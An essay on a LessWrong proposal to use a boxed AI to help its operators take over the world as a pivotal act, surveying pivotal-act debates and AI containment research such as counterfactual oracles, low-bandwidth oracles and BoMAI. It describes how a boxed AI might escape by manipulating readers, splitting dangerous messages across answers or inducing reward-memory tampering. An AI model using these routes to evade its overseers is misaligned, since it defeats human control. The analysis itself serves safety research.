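# Using a boxed AI to take over the world as a pivotal act

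## The proposal and its premises

Using a boxed AI to take over the world is a proposal from the debate about whether advanced AI will kill humanity and what the first people to build it should do. It combines two older ideas. A *pivotal act* is an action that changes the odds of a good long-run future so much that the strategic situation afterward is different in kind. A *box* is any set of restrictions on what an AI can sense, learn, send out or physically affect. The proposal is that if a boxed AI's answers would let its operators take over the world, and a takeover is a pivotal act, then nobody needs to build the more dangerous kind of AI that designs molecular machines and can escape.

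A commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, made the proposal in a few lines under a post about Eliezer Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had answered questions in an online chat in early September 2021, published on LessWrong as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. In *Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to set out, as a list, the model of the world behind those answers. *Re: Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion With Eliezer*, the post under which the proposal appeared, goes through that list item by item from a considerably more optimistic position than Yudkowsky's.

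### The comment thread

One item on the list concerned nanotechnology, which here means hypothetical molecular machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. On Mowshowitz's reading, Yudkowsky thinks such machines are certainly possible and are a core thing to ask an AGI for. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The post's author thought this unimportant, since an AGI could take over the world with computer hacking, social engineering and bribery. The commenter thought it mattered a great deal, and set out three levels of AGI:

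1. about as smart as a single human;
2. able to take over or destroy the entire world;
3. able to escape from a box by sending out plans for a self-replicating machine.

The commenter thought it fairly clear that each level demands more than the one before. The key question for the proposal is whether there is any time between them. An AI that can improve its own design may also get better at improving it, and this may repeat. *The Problem* uses I. J. Good's term for this, "intelligence explosion", while people in the thread call it "Foom". If this happens, an AI might go from the first level to the third before anyone could intervene. If it doesn't, perhaps because hardware is scarce, people could work on making AI safe between the first and second levels. The commenter thought they could also do so between the second and third, since they could plausibly box a level-two AI even if the same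 AI would destroy the world outside its box.

The post's author replied that an AGI would go straight from the first level to the second, subdue every competing intelligence, and then reach the third level at its own pace. The author also said that boxing it at the second level was not plausible.

The commenter answered with the example of an AI trained only to pick stocks and design nuclear weapons, and asked whether it would fail to let its owner take over the world or fail to stay in the box.

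The author answered that weapon designs are no use because uranium and industrial capacity are the bottleneck. The author also thought that some powerful AIs could probably be boxed, though perhaps not the simplest AI that could take over the world, if it resisted.

The commenter pointed out that people refined uranium in the 1940s without nanobots, and claimed to be able to work out how to take over the world with $1 trillion, a functional design for a nuclear missile and no further help from the AI. The commenter then asked whether, if it is possible to build a boxed AI that lets you take over the world, and taking over the world is a pivotal act, maybe we should do that.

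The author asked how, given that North Korea's leader has "basically those resources" and has not managed to conquer even South Korea.

The two of them are partly discussing different kinds of AI. The second level in the list is an AI that could take over the world itself, whereas the stock-picker would let its owner do it, which may require much less of the AI. An AI with no grasp of people, networks or strategy might still produce something that a person could use to conquer the world, and it would presumably be easier to confine than an AI that could do so alone. The author's first reply, about an AGI that subdues its competitors, is an argument against boxing an AI that could take over by itself, but it has little bearing on the stock-picker.

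### Why the first builders would have to act

The recommendation to take over the world only makes sense given how Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive. He expects very few groups to have it for somewhere between three months and two years, after which it spreads. In the September chat he guessed that DeepMind would build it first and that, unless some state stole the code straight away, another group would follow within about a year. If that group were Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. Two years after that, Facebook's AI lab, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies stealing from other intelligence agencies would all begin to have it, and he did not see how the world would survive that.

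The systems he has in mind become more capable when somebody adds computing power, and for a long stretch they are *misaligned*, pursuing ends their operators don't intend. People worry most about the case *What is it to solve the alignment problem* singles out, an AI takeover "flagrantly contrary" to what the systems' designers and users intend. Anyone who gives such a system too much computing power kills everybody. So it doesn't help much if the first three groups are careful, because the fourth may not be.

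Yudkowsky concludes from this that the early groups must use their AGI to stop the later ones. In a dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that month, he said the act has to "flip the gameboard" rather than let the game play out. His usual example is an AI that builds nanomachines to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. *Practically a Book Review*, a post about the dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the resulting dilemma for well-meaning builders. They may build the kind of *superintelligence* (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) that probably destroys the world, or they may waste their lead until somebody more foolish builds it.

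The proposal assumes that AGI will spread within a couple of years of its invention, that any one of its holders could end the world by accident, that no agreement will restrain all of them, and that nobody will have learned to align a powerful system in time. It also assumes that people can't perform the necessary act without advanced AI, since otherwise, as Yudkowsky remarked to Ngo, they could do it now.

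None of these premises is secure. Yudkowsky softened the one about agreement in a preface to the chat, after prompting from the researcher Andrew Critch. He acknowledged that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, and that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He is pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond those companies. *Re: Attempted Gears Analysis* rejects the assumption about accidents, arguing that AGI designs will vary a lot and that some will not be "world optimizers" at all. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero keeps its estimates of value separate from its choice of actions, and a superintelligent version of the value network alone would not be trying to steer the world. The paper also questions whether AGI would spread so easily by theft. A major intelligence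 agency could steal any code it liked, but it would have to risk a great deal of capital on scaling that code up, without knowing whose code was worth the investment.

The commenter did not defend the framework against any of this. They made the proposal "assuming of course" that the other person accepts Yudkowsky's pivotal-act framework, and so granted the framework only for argument's sake. A reader who thinks treaties could hold, or that AGI will not spread so fast, lacks the main reason to want a takeover but can still find the question about boxes interesting.

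For someone who does accept the framework, the proposal's appeal is clear. Another item on Mowshowitz's list is that an AI as safe as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is too weak for any pivotal act, while an AI strong enough for one is so strong that its operators need to trust its alignment, which was the original problem. The boxed AI is an attempt to find something in between, strong enough to be useful but weak enough to contain.

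### The argument set out

A *boxed AI*, more exactly, is one that can affect the world only through outputs that its operators receive and choose whether to act on. If it does nothing but answer questions, the usual name is an *oracle*. *Escape* means gaining influence on the world through channels the operators did not authorise. An AI that copies itself onto the internet has escaped, and so has one that talks a guard into connecting it. A *takeover* is the gaining of enough control over the world that no other actor can resist or build a rival AI, and a *takeover-enabling AI* is one whose help would let its operators carry that out. With those terms the proposal becomes an argument with four premises:

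1. Operators can box some takeover-enabling AI.
2. The outputs of that AI would be enough for them to take over the world.
3. Taking over the world is a pivotal act.
4. Building and using the boxed AI is less dangerous than building an AI that designs nanotechnology and can unbox itself.

Therefore they should build the boxed AI.

The commenter combined the first two premises in the phrase about a boxed AI "that allows you to take over the world". They are worth separating because making one true tends to make the other harder to achieve.

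**Premise 1** requires that the first builders can make a boxable, takeover-enabling AI within the few months or years they have, not just that such an AI is possible. They also need some way to know that they have stopped short of the third level, and the box has to hold for the whole takeover, while people read the outputs and act on them. Elsewhere, the post's author commented only "Yes. Definitely." on Mowshowitz's claim that people should assume an unaligned AGI powerful enough for pivotal acts can "hack" anyone foolish enough to talk to it through a text channel. If so, a box with a text channel will not hold such an AGI. The author also predicted that some powerful AIs can be boxed, which is consistent with this only if those AIs are not unaligned AGIs of that strength. Premise 1 therefore requires an AI that can enable a takeover without being such an AGI, and the stock-picker is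 the only candidate in the thread.

Another problem is that the third level treats escape and the design of nanomachines as one accomplishment, when escaping may be far easier. *Sizes of superintelligence* gives a similar informal scale, which also puts nanobots high up, above an AI that does a century of humanity's work in a year. But it puts an AI that escapes its box onto the internet near the bottom, below the point where risks to human survival begin. If that order is right, an AI could escape before it could take over, and the gap the proposal depends on doesn't exist. Both scales are only considered guesses, but premise 1 needs the thread's ordering, and the commenter gave no argument for it beyond finding it pretty clear.

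**Premise 2** must be true of the *same* AI in the *same* box, because the plan needs one system that both stays confined and gives answers that would make it possible to take over the world. A second commenter on the post saw this difficulty in a different safety measure, the author's idea of a dial that forces an AI to use simple models. The dial would have to make the AI simple enough to understand and too simple to deceive anyone, yet leave it powerful enough to invent things. The commenter had a "strong hunch" that no setting does both.

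The AI's outputs also have to be enough for these particular operators to take over the world with the money, factories and followers they have, before other groups catch up. The reply about North Korea applies here, since a state can have weapons and an obedient population and still be unable to expand beyond its own border. And the outputs have to be what they appear to be. A misaligned AI might hand over a design that does something its operators did not ask for, and if they build it anyway, boxing the AI will have achieved very little.

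**Premise 3** requires more than a takeover as defined above. Such a takeover would stop anyone else from building a rival AI, including one that kills everyone, but a pivotal act, in the current sense, also has to make the long-run future better. The premise therefore holds only if the operators keep control for long enough, avoid building a lethal AI themselves, and do something tolerable with their power. The post's author fears an AI that takes over "because someone deliberately told it to" far more than one that takes over by accident. The proposal is to do something very close to the former, with people doing more of the work.

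**Premise 4** compares two whole courses of action. The risks of using a boxed AI include bad advice, war with those who resist, and whatever the winners do afterwards, as well as the box failing. The commenter describes the alternative as an AI that unboxes itself, which is a little unfair. Yudkowsky hoped for an *aligned* AGI that would do a dangerous piece of engineering on its operators' behalf, and he complained that nobody would manage to align one in the two years available. The fair comparison is therefore between confining an AI that may be misaligned and trying to align a stronger one, with a high chance of failing.

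That is a low bar. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky later wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A plan for world conquest could be appalling by any ordinary standard and still be better than the alternatives as he sees them. The bar is higher if nanotechnology takes longer to develop than he assumes. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI that can't yet replace the humans it depends on may cooperate with them for a while, whatever its ultimate goals, and that people could use that time to finish aligning it or shut it down. On that view, the stronger AI is a less immediate threat, and the boxed AI has less of an advantage over it.

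Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, which the commenter left unstated, that the boxed AI and the nanotechnology-designing AI are the only two options. Being safer than the nanotechnology-designing AI is a reason to build the boxed one only if there is nothing better to do. The commenter's opening remarks contain a third option, which is to keep a level-two AI in its box and spend the time working on alignment, with no conquest. Yudkowsky told Ngo that melting the GPUs was not the easiest pivotal act to align and that he had another in mind, which he did not describe. Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, asks readers to imagine the world's devices made much more secure, along with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that physically shut down any infrastructure that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution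 imposed it on everybody, but several states and companies could also build it up together without anyone taking over the world.

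## Is taking over the world a pivotal act?

The commenter assumed that taking over the world is a pivotal act. Whether it is depends on the definition of "pivotal act", which has changed over the years, and on what those who take over do afterward.

### The definition

Yudkowsky defined the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he wrote something like a private textbook on AI alignment. The term only became common in discussions of AI risk around 2021. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same timescale. Researchers also use the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning events that settle a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

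Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that would decide the long-run future, including a misaligned AI taking over the universe. That month an editor changed the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to restrict the term to good events, because people kept needing a word for those alone. How hard pivotal acts tend to be depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts as one, since destroying it looks much easier than saving it.

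Premise 3 would be easier to defend under the older usage, because permanently conquering the world would be pivotal almost regardless of what the conqueror did with it.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a *guarded* term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and shouldn't. He was warning against presenting a project as vital to surviving AI and then, when someone shows that it isn't, arguing that it is still relevant by some longer route. For example, a researcher with a grant for AI safety might write about self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work, and could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but trucking is one of a great many influences on the world economy, and the paper would hardly change anyone's chance of survival. Yudkowsky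 thinks an AI that only proves mathematical theorems would also make little difference, unless somebody finds an extremely clever use for it.

He illustrates the distinction with a deck of mostly ordinary cards and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A better chess or stock-trading program is an ordinary card, because the research that produced it will go on to produce stronger systems. A card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although that would be very desirable. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues. A joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace would matter enormously, but it wouldn't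 necessarily be good, since it would rule out the red aces too.

The most useful example for judging a takeover is about speed. Suppose an AI that can't model human minds in much detail can still build nanotechnology. Its operators have it scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software ("uploads") 10,000 times faster than normal. This is pivotal even though it doesn't save the world, since the researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail. Nobody else would have uploads, and the researchers could do a century of research in less than four days. They would go from racing the rest of the world at equal speed to having practically unlimited time to check their work.

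A takeover is also supposed to give researchers more time, but it does so by holding everyone else back while the researchers work at the usual pace. If alignment needs a century of work, the uploads need four undisturbed days, while the conqueror has to hold power for a hundred years. The conqueror could shorten that by putting far more than fifty people on the problem, to the extent that the work can be divided up, but would still have to hold power for longer than the uploads need.

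### Applying the definition to the proposal

Arbital also lists events that do and don't qualify as pivotal, and "making a billion dollars on the stock market" is among those that don't. The commenter wanted $1 trillion, a thousand times as much, but that wouldn't qualify either if AI research elsewhere carried on as before. Whether the plan is a pivotal act therefore depends on the conquest that the profits would pay for.

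The other entry, which Yudkowsky lists as a *borderline* case, is a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies. A competent conqueror would end up with roughly that, though one who neglected the monitoring would have less.

The list of potential pivotal acts offers more support for counting a takeover as one. It includes using a limited AI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. A takeover that did this could qualify even if it didn't last. But it would qualify because it prevented hostile superintelligences, not because somebody ruled the world.

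"Taking over the world" conflates three achievements: winning control, using it to stop rival AI projects, and keeping them stopped until somebody solves alignment. The operators could win control without achieving the other two.

Suppose first that the operators win and then continue their own AI programme. They have no competitors left, so they have one less reason to hurry. But on Yudkowsky's assumptions, a single project that adds too much computing power kills everyone, and winning a war doesn't teach anybody how much is too much. The odds of survival improve only if the operators use the lack of competition to slow down.

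Suppose they stop all AI development, but their regime falls after five years. Engineers still know how to make chips, and the survivors resent the regime for taking the chips away. Whether this was a pivotal act depends on what people did with the time. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2022 LessWrong post by Raemon, objects to stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can count if it comes with a plan for using it. If a second plan would secure a good future provided that humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, then six years is enough, and the five-year regime falls just short. Another commenter's default pivotal act was to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in the meantime, because they expected alignment to be much easier once people know what AGI looks like.

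The person who gave the six-year example preferred acts that allow a delay of any length, because predictions that people will achieve something very novel within a set number of years are often wrong. That standard seems right for judging a takeover, since nobody has a reliable estimate of how long alignment will take. A similar disagreement arose over whether launching nuclear weapons at every semiconductor factory on Earth would be pivotal. One commenter said it would not, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation, or algorithms would improve until the old chips were good enough for AGI. Another replied that if AI was otherwise going to kill everyone in six months to two years, ten extra years would add five to twenty times as much time to work on the problem as people would otherwise have.

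In a third kind of failure, a regime controls every army and government but can't find a hidden AI project. Strictly speaking, it hasn't completed its takeover, although it would look to everyone as if it had. How likely this is depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, which argues for a worldwide moratorium, counts it as extraordinary luck that training AI models takes massive computing resources, since this makes a ban enforceable. A data centre is hard to hide, but a dangerous AI may not always need one if algorithms keep improving. Yudkowsky's examples involve destroying every cluster of more than four GPUs, or preventing anyone from networking two of them together, which suggests that he doesn't expect dangerous projects to stay large for long. People discussing those examples pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work,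 that a project could spread its computation over many small machines, and that chip designers might learn to disguise their products. A regime would have to keep up with more of these developments if alignment took longer.

A takeover can be pivotal even if it might fail in these ways. If we use the figures from the deck of cards, the chance of a good future is 10% if nobody intervenes and 90% if rival projects stay stopped until alignment is solved. A takeover with a 50% chance of stopping them for that long, and no effect otherwise, raises the overall chance of a good future to 50%, which is surely a drastic increase. If the takeover has only a 5% chance of success, the overall chance rises to 14%, which is an improvement but closer to the card that Yudkowsky says isn't pivotal. Both estimates are optimistic, because a failed takeover could easily leave the chance below 10%.

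### Whether destroying the chips would be enough

Some people who discuss pivotal acts prefer not to talk about conquest. In one exchange, a critic described the strategy as building an AI that can take over the world without killing anyone, installing a benevolent interim regime, and then working out what to do with unlimited power. A defender replied that "taking over the world" was misleading because past conquerors fought over limited spoils. In this case, the defender argued, everyone would die if nobody acted, and there would be more than enough resources for everyone afterwards, so it mattered much less who acted. The defender admitted that the risks and moral hazards would still be serious.

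But it isn't clear that anybody could stop all rival projects *without* taking over. A commenter on Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* wrote that they had never understood what the successful team is supposed to do after melting the GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. So the team would need an AI capable of defeating every country's military, and it would probably have to govern as well to prevent society from collapsing.

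Defenders of the idea agree that melting the world's GPUs once isn't pivotal. Yudkowsky's example also includes surviving the reaction of governments and everyone else who would try to stop it, and preventing anyone from building new clusters. If Iceland melted the GPUs and somebody then bombed its servers or arrested its researchers, the act would have failed. Defenders also think the act might take less fighting than the objection assumes. Nanomachines that can find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, and a credible threat to do so might be enough. One defender thought it plausible that the whole world would give in to such a display of force for ten years or so, but admitted that this sounds surprising and that a plan that didn't rely on it would be better.

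The objection helps the case for the boxed-AI proposal. If any act that stops AI development requires defeating the world's armies and then governing, a takeover is part of melting the GPUs rather than an extravagant alternative to it. The replies to the objection help the proposal much less. They rely on machines that keep finding and destroying hardware after the first strike, and the boxed AI is attractive because it can't design such machines. Its operators could destroy known chip factories with missiles, but to find new ones they would need inspectors, informers and police in every country for as long as alignment remained unsolved. Whether they could win the initial war is a separate problem.

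### Whether the winners would have time

*Shutting down all competing AI projects* argues that even if the winners manage all of this, they might not gain much time, because of "internal time pressure" within their group.

The post's main scenario is deliberately generous. A group has been raising its own intelligence in successive generations, trying each new method on only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. The group builds a limited AI that uploads everyone in it, removes all outside threats and gives them unlimited time. The limited AI will let them launch a far more powerful AI to reorganise the world if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

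Then the newest and cleverest generation realises that the latest method has altered its values. The others may discover this at any time and disenfranchise it. To have a say in what the final AI does, its members must persuade everybody to launch that AI soon, using a design that has been around for years but that no one has examined thoroughly. They are probably very persuasive. Popular designs can have terrible flaws. The post's example is a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Under that version, an AI would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this flaw for many years.

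The post also describes a more ordinary case, in which a large population controls the limited AI and a launch needs two thirds of the vote. One party has the votes today, but its share shrinks every year, so it launches the AI it favours while it still can. This case seems closer to a takeover, because a regime that had just conquered the world would presumably have factions too, as well as an ageing leader and a succession to settle.

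One commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal by definition. Another replied that it can still be pivotal, since the fifty uploaded researchers might fail as well and the definition only requires a drastic increase in the chance of a win. The second commenter reads Arbital more accurately. The post's author accepted the correction but wanted to leave open whether launching the limited AI was good at all. Shutting down every rival makes extinction less likely, but it also gives the survivors a chance to competently build an AI with a badly chosen goal, which could be worse than extinction. A third commenter remarked that people may not be able to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal. This is a problem for the operators of a boxed AI, who would have to decide whether to start a war based on that judgment.

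### Reaching the same outcome without a conqueror

Critch accepts that humanity may need a drastic change of course, but objects to one actor trying to bring it about alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he calls the safer state a *pivotal outcome*, and he calls the work of many institutions, each contributing a part, a *pivotal process*. For example, some organisations might design his pulse emitters for shutting down rogue AI, while others install them in their own jurisdictions. Critch thinks this would be safer, because it needn't change the whole world at once, and easier, because nobody would have to fear a lab planning to overturn everything. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the emitters would be enough.

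Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. Another commenter thought that an emitter would in practice be a missile with a small warhead, and asked what would happen if a system based in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A third suspected that any system complicated enough to recognise rogue AI would be complicated enough to hack. These are good questions, but anyone who took over the world would have to fight a war and then answer nearly all of them too.

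The moratorium in *Please Don't Win the AI Race* is a more conventional pivotal process. It would begin as a treaty between the United States and China and grow into a global accord over several years, though it too could involve force, with nuclear reprisals as a last resort against violators. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, from Yudkowsky's institute, quotes a similar hope that humanity will coordinate worldwide to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop uploading or more intelligent humans, who could then find a solution. Both approaches would stop rival projects and keep them stopped without anyone taking over the world. If either is feasible, a takeover is an unnecessarily violent way to achieve the same result, and Yudkowsky's framework needs one only because it assumes that neither is.

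### Whether the concept is misleading

Some people think "pivotal act" is a poor way to frame the problem. In the discussion under Raemon's post, one critic argued that the term draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages heroics. A nuclear power plant is safe mostly because engineers have intervened at many points and added layers of defence. The critic granted that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting down the reactor safely, but said that very little of the safety of nuclear power comes from such raids. The critic also thought that people like pivotal acts because they replace a messy problem with a tidy one, and that the tidy one is harder. The critic challenged others to give examples of pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

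A defender was unconvinced, arguing that AGI will be something new, with its own causes and effects, so the lack of precedents is weak evidence about it. In the defender's view, "Complex problems rarely have dramatic solutions" may be a good rule, but it doesn't help people recognize an exception, and those who rely on it too heavily in this case will die. The critic answered that many small pressures might still add up, such as developers' commercial reasons to want AI that does what they intend, but didn't claim that this one would be enough by itself.

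Their disagreement comes down to whether a gradual path to safety exists and whether ordinary incentives would push the world along it. The critic's position counts especially against the takeover proposal, since it is hard to think of a clearer case of seizing control by force. If small improvements in security, monitoring and alignment can add up to safety, they are very valuable, and a war for control of the world would put most of them at risk. If they can't, the case for drastic action is much stronger.

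Raemon was unsure how to think about pivotal acts and didn't necessarily disagree with the critic, but he defended the strict usage of the term. He wrote that people who dislike the concept should stop using the term rather than change its meaning. He thought it captured the important point that humanity has to get out of the period in which somebody could destroy the world with AI, and that many plans that sound helpful wouldn't achieve this, even in combination. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe end any plan implies. The commenter's plan for the boxed AI stops at taking over the world. It would need to cover at least how the new rulers will learn to align an AI and how they will know when it is safe to let other people build one.

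## What a box restricts and what it leaves useful

The two people in the LessWrong thread disagreed about whether anyone could box an AI that makes a takeover possible, but neither described the box. Boxes vary widely in what they restrict, and the strictest let out very little that anyone could use.

### What a box can restrict

The most obvious thing to restrict is the AI's physical reach. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests keeping the computer in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), giving it no moving parts, surrounding the cage with explosives and burying everything in a concrete bunker. The paper recommends crude precautions over clever ones because an AI might hack an electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall without limbs.

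Operators can also restrict the AI's output, for example by allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They can restrict its input by withholding facts about the world or by running it inside several layers of simulated computers. The paper argues that withholding facts is less useful, because a superintelligence could infer a huge amount from the questions alone and its operators couldn't tell how much they had given away. This objection matters for the thread's stock-picker, which would be safe mainly because nobody had taught it about people or computer networks.

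Finally, designers can restrict the AI's incentives. If they arrange its rewards so that it gains nothing by escaping, it has no reason to look for flaws in the rest of the box.

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested confining early AIs to simulated worlds, and noted that merely observing such a world lets information out of it. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a long analysis of how to control an oracle. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes boxing as one of four ways to limit what an AI can do, along with incentives, "stunting" (giving the AI poor hardware or data) and tripwires that shut the AI down if it becomes dangerous.

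A major attraction of boxing is that the builders don't have to describe human values to the AI. People with opposed politics would want different things from an AI that acts on its own, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. If the operators use an oracle to take over, though, their values still decide what happens to the world.

Most people who work on boxes intend them for something more modest than taking over the world. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) regard containment as a way to test AIs while researchers develop something more robust, and say it is not a long-term solution. The takeover plan would require more from a box, because the operators would be relying on the AI's answers before anyone had made it trustworthy.

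### Whether containment is impossible in principle

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that fundamental limits on computing rule out containment. The argument starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church studied in the 1930s. They showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

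No program can examine every program and always report correctly whether running it would harm people. Suppose one could, and call it Harm. Take any program T and write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program is harmful only if T stops, so we could use Harm to determine whether T stops. Turing and Church showed that no program can do this for every T. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that no procedure can contain it, where containing it means stopping it from acting whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

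The proof seems correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, and the operators of a box need to check only one AI. It is easy to show that a program that prints the number 7 and stops does nothing else. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains.

Operators can also be overcautious and reject every output that they can't show to be harmless. They would throw away many harmless outputs, but the theorem doesn't rule this out. It only rules out correctly classifying every output as harmful or harmless. The proof itself depends on a kind of box. It assumes that T can't hurt anyone while it runs, because an idealised computer has no contact with the outside world.

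The paper answers that restricted programs would be useless for the problems people want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but computability theory can't settle whether restricted programs are useful. The theorem does mean that operators shouldn't hope for a universal test of whether an output is dangerous, so they need a particular design whose limits they can analyse.

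### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two such designs, starting from a pessimistic model. The model assumes that at least one of the many answers an oracle could give would eventually lead people to release it. It also assumes that escaping earns the highest possible reward, so a sufficiently clever oracle will give that answer. Strengthening the box doesn't help, because the danger comes from what the operators read.

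Their *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for escaping. The operators ask it to predict some number F, such as a share price in three months' time, and it gives an answer o. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits to learn the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it was. The rest of the time the oracle gets nothing. The operators switch it off and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

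R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which the oracle expects to score best by reporting what it really expects. A common one is −(F − o)². If the oracle expects F to be 40 on average, its expected penalty is the variance of F, which it can't change, plus (40 − o)², so it should answer 40.

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, even if the answer gets it released. It is rewarded only when the answer is erased before anyone reads it, and then the answer can't influence anybody. Its best answer is therefore the value it expects F to have if nobody sees the answer.

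Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it would make 7.8. As intended, the network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when people read them. For the same company, an oracle rewarded for being right when people read its answers could have predicted 10.5 and been exactly right, because the prediction would have made itself true. In a more complicated world, such self-fulfilling answers might include ones that manipulate the reader, but the counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for finding them.

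All this assumes that the oracle can't fool or hack the automatic scorer. The operators also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, since the first might expect this and predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer. The scorer also has to be able to determine the correct answer even when nobody has read the prediction. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after every erasure. However, the design doesn't limit the length of the answer.

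### An oracle that chooses from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* earns rewards for answers that people read, but it has to choose them from a list prepared in advance. The operators either check that every entry is safe or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. They might list n companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes r-th, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle might still prefer an answer that would get it released, but no such answer is on the list.

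The box is safe because it lets out little information. A bit is a choice between two options, so 10 bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and a choice among 1,000 preset answers carries about 10 bits. A one-megabyte design file contains 8 million bits, so sending it 10 bits at a time would take 800,000 answers, or about eighteen months at one answer a minute.

Sending a long message in pieces can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can check the first half before they ask for the second, there is no problem. If they can judge the halves only together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit if it gets them released. A single oracle that cares about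 its total reward over many questions could supply both halves itself, so its reward must depend only on the current answer.

Because people read these answers, self-fulfilling predictions are a problem again. The design works worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it, so it is best suited to questions whose right answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle answers.

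### An AI in a sealed room with its operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", which prints text on a screen for a human operator. The operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The computer and the operator are in a sealed room. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any rewards still to come in that episode are zero.

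BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then that reward is final, so gaining power outside would not increase it.

Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in this argument. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory. BoMAI considers many models of how the world works and acts on the most probable one. In some of these models its reward is the number the operator gave, and in others it is whatever number the memory contains. If BoMAI acts on a model of the second kind, it might get more reward by tricking the operator into setting off events outside the box that end with someone altering the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both kinds of model fit the evidence equally well.

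The paper's solution is to penalise models that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, each extra cell halves the weight. Tracking the room alone should take less memory than tracking both the room and the outside world, so a severe enough penalty should favour the harmless models.

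Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. In the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes, and it needs the mentor less and less. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI will eventually settle permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

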